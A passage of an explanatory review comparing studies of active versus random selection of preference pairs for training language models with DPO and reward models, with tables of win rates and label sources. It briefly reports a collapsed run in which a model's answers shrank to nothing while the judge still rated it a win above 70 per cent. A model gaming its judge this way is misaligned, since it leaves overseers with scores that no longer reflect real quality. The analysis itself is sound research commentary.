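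In a separate experiment, Guo and colleagues trained on the tenth of UltraFeedback with the highest variance and got a final win rate of 37.0 per cent, against 36.4 per cent for the full dataset. They present this as evidence that selection can reduce the need for human labels, but they didn't train on a random tenth, which might have done nearly as well. They also describe the labels as human, although the ratings in UltraFeedback come from GPT-4.

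### When random pairs were hard to beat

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports the strongest evidence against active selection. The experiments used online DPO, in which the system being trained writes answers, a judge labels some pairs of them, and the system trains on those labels before writing more. The active rule, modelled on Muldrew's, first picks the prompts on which the system is least certain what to write, then the pairs with the largest difference in implied score. In DPO, an answer's implied score reflects how much more likely the system has become to write it since training began.

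The researchers trained four language models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters to be harmless, helpful or good at following instructions. The judges were three reward models and three versions of GPT-5. After training, the same judge compared the trained model's answers with those of the model it started from. The researchers also checked whether the trained model performed worse on seven standard benchmarks. They ran each of the 27 combinations three times with each selection method.

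Random pairs gave the higher average win rate in 17 of the 27 combinations, including all six with a GPT-5 judge:

| Task and system | Judge | Win rate, random | Win rate, active | Benchmark change, random | Benchmark change, active |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, Llama 3B | GPT-5-mini | 85.5% | 78.5% | +0.1 | +1.2 |
| Harmlessness, Qwen 1.7B | GPT-5-mini | 85.1% | 66.4% | +0.5 | +0.7 |
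| Harmlessness, Gemma 2B | GPT-5-mini | 68.5% | 65.1% | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Instructions, Qwen 7B | GPT-5 | 54.7% | 49.0% | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| Instructions, Qwen 7B | GPT-5-mini | 58.1% | 51.6% | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Instructions, Qwen 7B | GPT-5-nano | 53.4% | 49.1% | +0.3 | 0.0 |

Each cycle of labelling and training also took about 20 times as long with active selection (181 seconds) as with random pairs (9 seconds). The extra time is a serious drawback when a model supplies the labels in seconds, but it would matter much less if people needed several minutes to compare each pair of long answers.

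Oh and colleagues found one possible benefit of active selection. When they trained Gemma 2B to be harmless with two of the reward models as judges, random selection lowered its average benchmark accuracy by about 10 and 12 points, while active selection left it almost unchanged. Results varied widely between runs because some runs collapsed and others didn't. In one collapse, Gemma's answers shrank from about 200 characters to nothing, and the judge still gave it a win rate above 70 per cent.

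This protection wasn't reliable. Average accuracy fell by more than nine points in six of the 27 combinations with random pairs and in three with active selection. In one of those three, random pairs caused no damage. With only three runs each, a difference of six to three could easily be chance.

The results are good evidence against this rule, but they don't test the wider idea of choosing informative pairs. The rule picks pairs for which the system's implied scores already show a clear winner. In DPO, the effect of a pair on training is proportional to the probability the system gives to the wrong answer being preferred. If the implied lead is three points and the judge agrees with it, that probability is only 5 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for an even pair. The rule therefore selects many pairs from which the system has little to learn, unless the judge disagrees. At the start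 of training the implied scores are all equal, so the second step of the rule can't distinguish between pairs.

Oh and colleagues also trained a system without a separate reward model. A selection rule that makes scores for unseen answers more accurate, as in the experiments of Shen and colleagues, might not produce a better system after online DPO. Neither experiment tests the other's outcome.

### Who supplied the labels

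| Experiment | Source of labels | Baseline | Result of active selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues, test of the rule | Program that knew the true reward | Random pairs | Worse on some tasks |
| Christiano and colleagues, main runs | Human contractors, live | No random pairs | No comparison possible |
| Shin and colleagues, simulations | Program that knew the true reward | Random pairs | Ensemble disagreement better on four of five tasks |
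| Shin and colleagues, pilot | Six people, who had already answered | Other selection methods | Ensemble disagreement best |
| Adikari and colleagues | Scripted teachers | Random pairs | Slightly better |
| Shen and colleagues | Golden reward model | Other selection methods | D-optimal design best |
| Zhao and Jun | Existing human labels | Random pairs and four rules | Better, sometimes within the margin of error |
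| *Which Pairs to Compare*, film reviews | Sentiment classifier | Arbitrary pairs | Better |
| *Which Pairs to Compare*, Anthropic data | Existing human labels | Arbitrary pairs | Better |
| Guo and colleagues, half of the prompts | Reward model | Random prompts | Better by 0.2 to 3.4 points |
| Oh and colleagues | Three reward models and GPT-5 | Random pairs | No reliable gain |

Active selection is easier with simulated annotators that follow a single score. Their preferences form cycles only by chance, they don't divide into groups with different tastes, and they don't overlook errors such as a wrong dose in the last paragraph of an answer. An even split between two answers therefore means that their scores are close, as most selection rules assume. If the reward model can represent the annotators' scores, changing the mix of pairs doesn't change the scores that training converges to.

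A program that always picks the item with the higher true reward makes the task even easier. If two clips are 0.1 points apart, it takes about 1,100 labels from people who follow the Bradley–Terry model to identify the better clip reliably by majority vote, as in the earlier example of low attention, but only one label from the program. A rule that selects close pairs will therefore seem far more efficient with this program than with people.

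Simulated labels still don't guarantee that active selection succeeds, as the traffic task and the results of Oh and colleagues show. In Oh and colleagues' experiments, the active rule had the higher win rate in 10 of the 21 combinations with a reward model as the judge, and in none of the six with GPT-5, which compares answers directly and need not follow a single score. This fits the suspicion that active selection works better when annotators follow a single score, but six combinations are few, and three of them used a language model that was never paired with a reward-model judge.

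The experiments with human labels are more encouraging, but they reuse labels collected in advance. In the pilot by Shin and colleagues, six people each judged 100 random pairs, and the program then chose from these pairs. On the medium maze, choosing pairs by ensemble disagreement led to a score of 122.6, compared with 134.6 for the true reward and about 45 for random behaviour. Zhao and Jun also reused existing labels, from Anthropic, and all 50 of their runs used the same set of human choices.

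A replay can't show how people would respond to the pairs a rule selects. The original raters saw a mixture of easy and hard pairs. If a rule selects only hard ones, raters may slow down, get tired or begin to guess. A replay with one label per pair also can't provide a second label for the same pair, so it can't reveal the risk that a rule will keep selecting a pair that nobody can judge.

Christiano and colleagues also had people compare the pairs that their rule selected. On most Atari games, a set of human labels often worked about as well as a set of simulated labels 40 per cent smaller. On Q*bert, where short clips can be confusing, the system trained on human labels never learned to get past the first level. The researchers ran each task only once with people and never gave them random pairs.

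None of the experiments in the table combines live raters, pairs chosen for them by a rule, and a random control. The earlier study of English examination essays combined all three and found no clear advantage for adaptive pairs. This result may not carry over to reward models, because essays have separate scores and no shared features.

### Why the results differ

The choice of rule explains a good part of the conflict. Choosing pairs with the largest predicted difference did worse than D-optimal design in the experiments of Shen and colleagues, and a rule that ends with the same step failed to beat random pairs in those of Oh and colleagues. The success of high-variance prompts, which also have large differences between answers, is compatible with these results because Guo and colleagues measured the differences with an outside reward model. A large difference could therefore reflect something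 the system in training had not yet learned. In online DPO, the differences came from the system's own implied scores and reflected what it had already learned.

The number of labels must matter too, since any two methods that label the whole pool end up with the same data. In simulations, *Which Pairs to Compare* found that random pairs improved as the budget grew but remained less efficient. The same paper also found a gain with 80,400 human labels, so the benefit isn't limited to small budgets. Cheap labels also reduce the benefit. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 comparisons of short clips cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, while the computing for an Atari game cost about $25, so halving the labels would have saved less than a third of the total.

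Oh and colleagues attribute their result to the pool of answers. They argue that a modern language model already writes answers varied and relevant enough for a random pair to be informative, but they didn't test this by changing the pool. The simulations in *Which Pairs to Compare* suggest that whether random pairs are good enough depends on the model. When the starting model wrote the same few answers most of the time, sampling answers in proportion to how often the model wrote them did badly, and careful selection helped a lot. A larger pool may also give a selection rule more to choose from. In the pilot by Shin and colleagues, combining all six people's labels gave better results than most individuals' labels did, which the researchers attribute to the larger pool. But when Shen and colleagues doubled the number of prompts they drew in each round, it made little difference.

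Oh and colleagues' other explanation is that strong language models have little left to gain from selection, but the evidence for this is even weaker. Their largest system has 7 billion parameters, and Shen and colleagues found that D-optimal design helped with language models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. However, those language models only supplied features for a small reward model, so the comparison isn't a fair test. Oh and colleagues leave open what would happen with 70 billion parameters or more.

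Which method wins can depend on how success is measured. In all three harmlessness experiments with GPT-5-mini as the judge, random pairs gave the higher win rate, but active selection gave the better benchmark results. Most studies that favour active selection measure something closer to what their selection rule aims at, such as the ranking of answers by the same golden model that supplied the labels. Zhao and Jun used two judges that had no part in the labelling, and with those judges some of the gains were too small to distinguish from zero.
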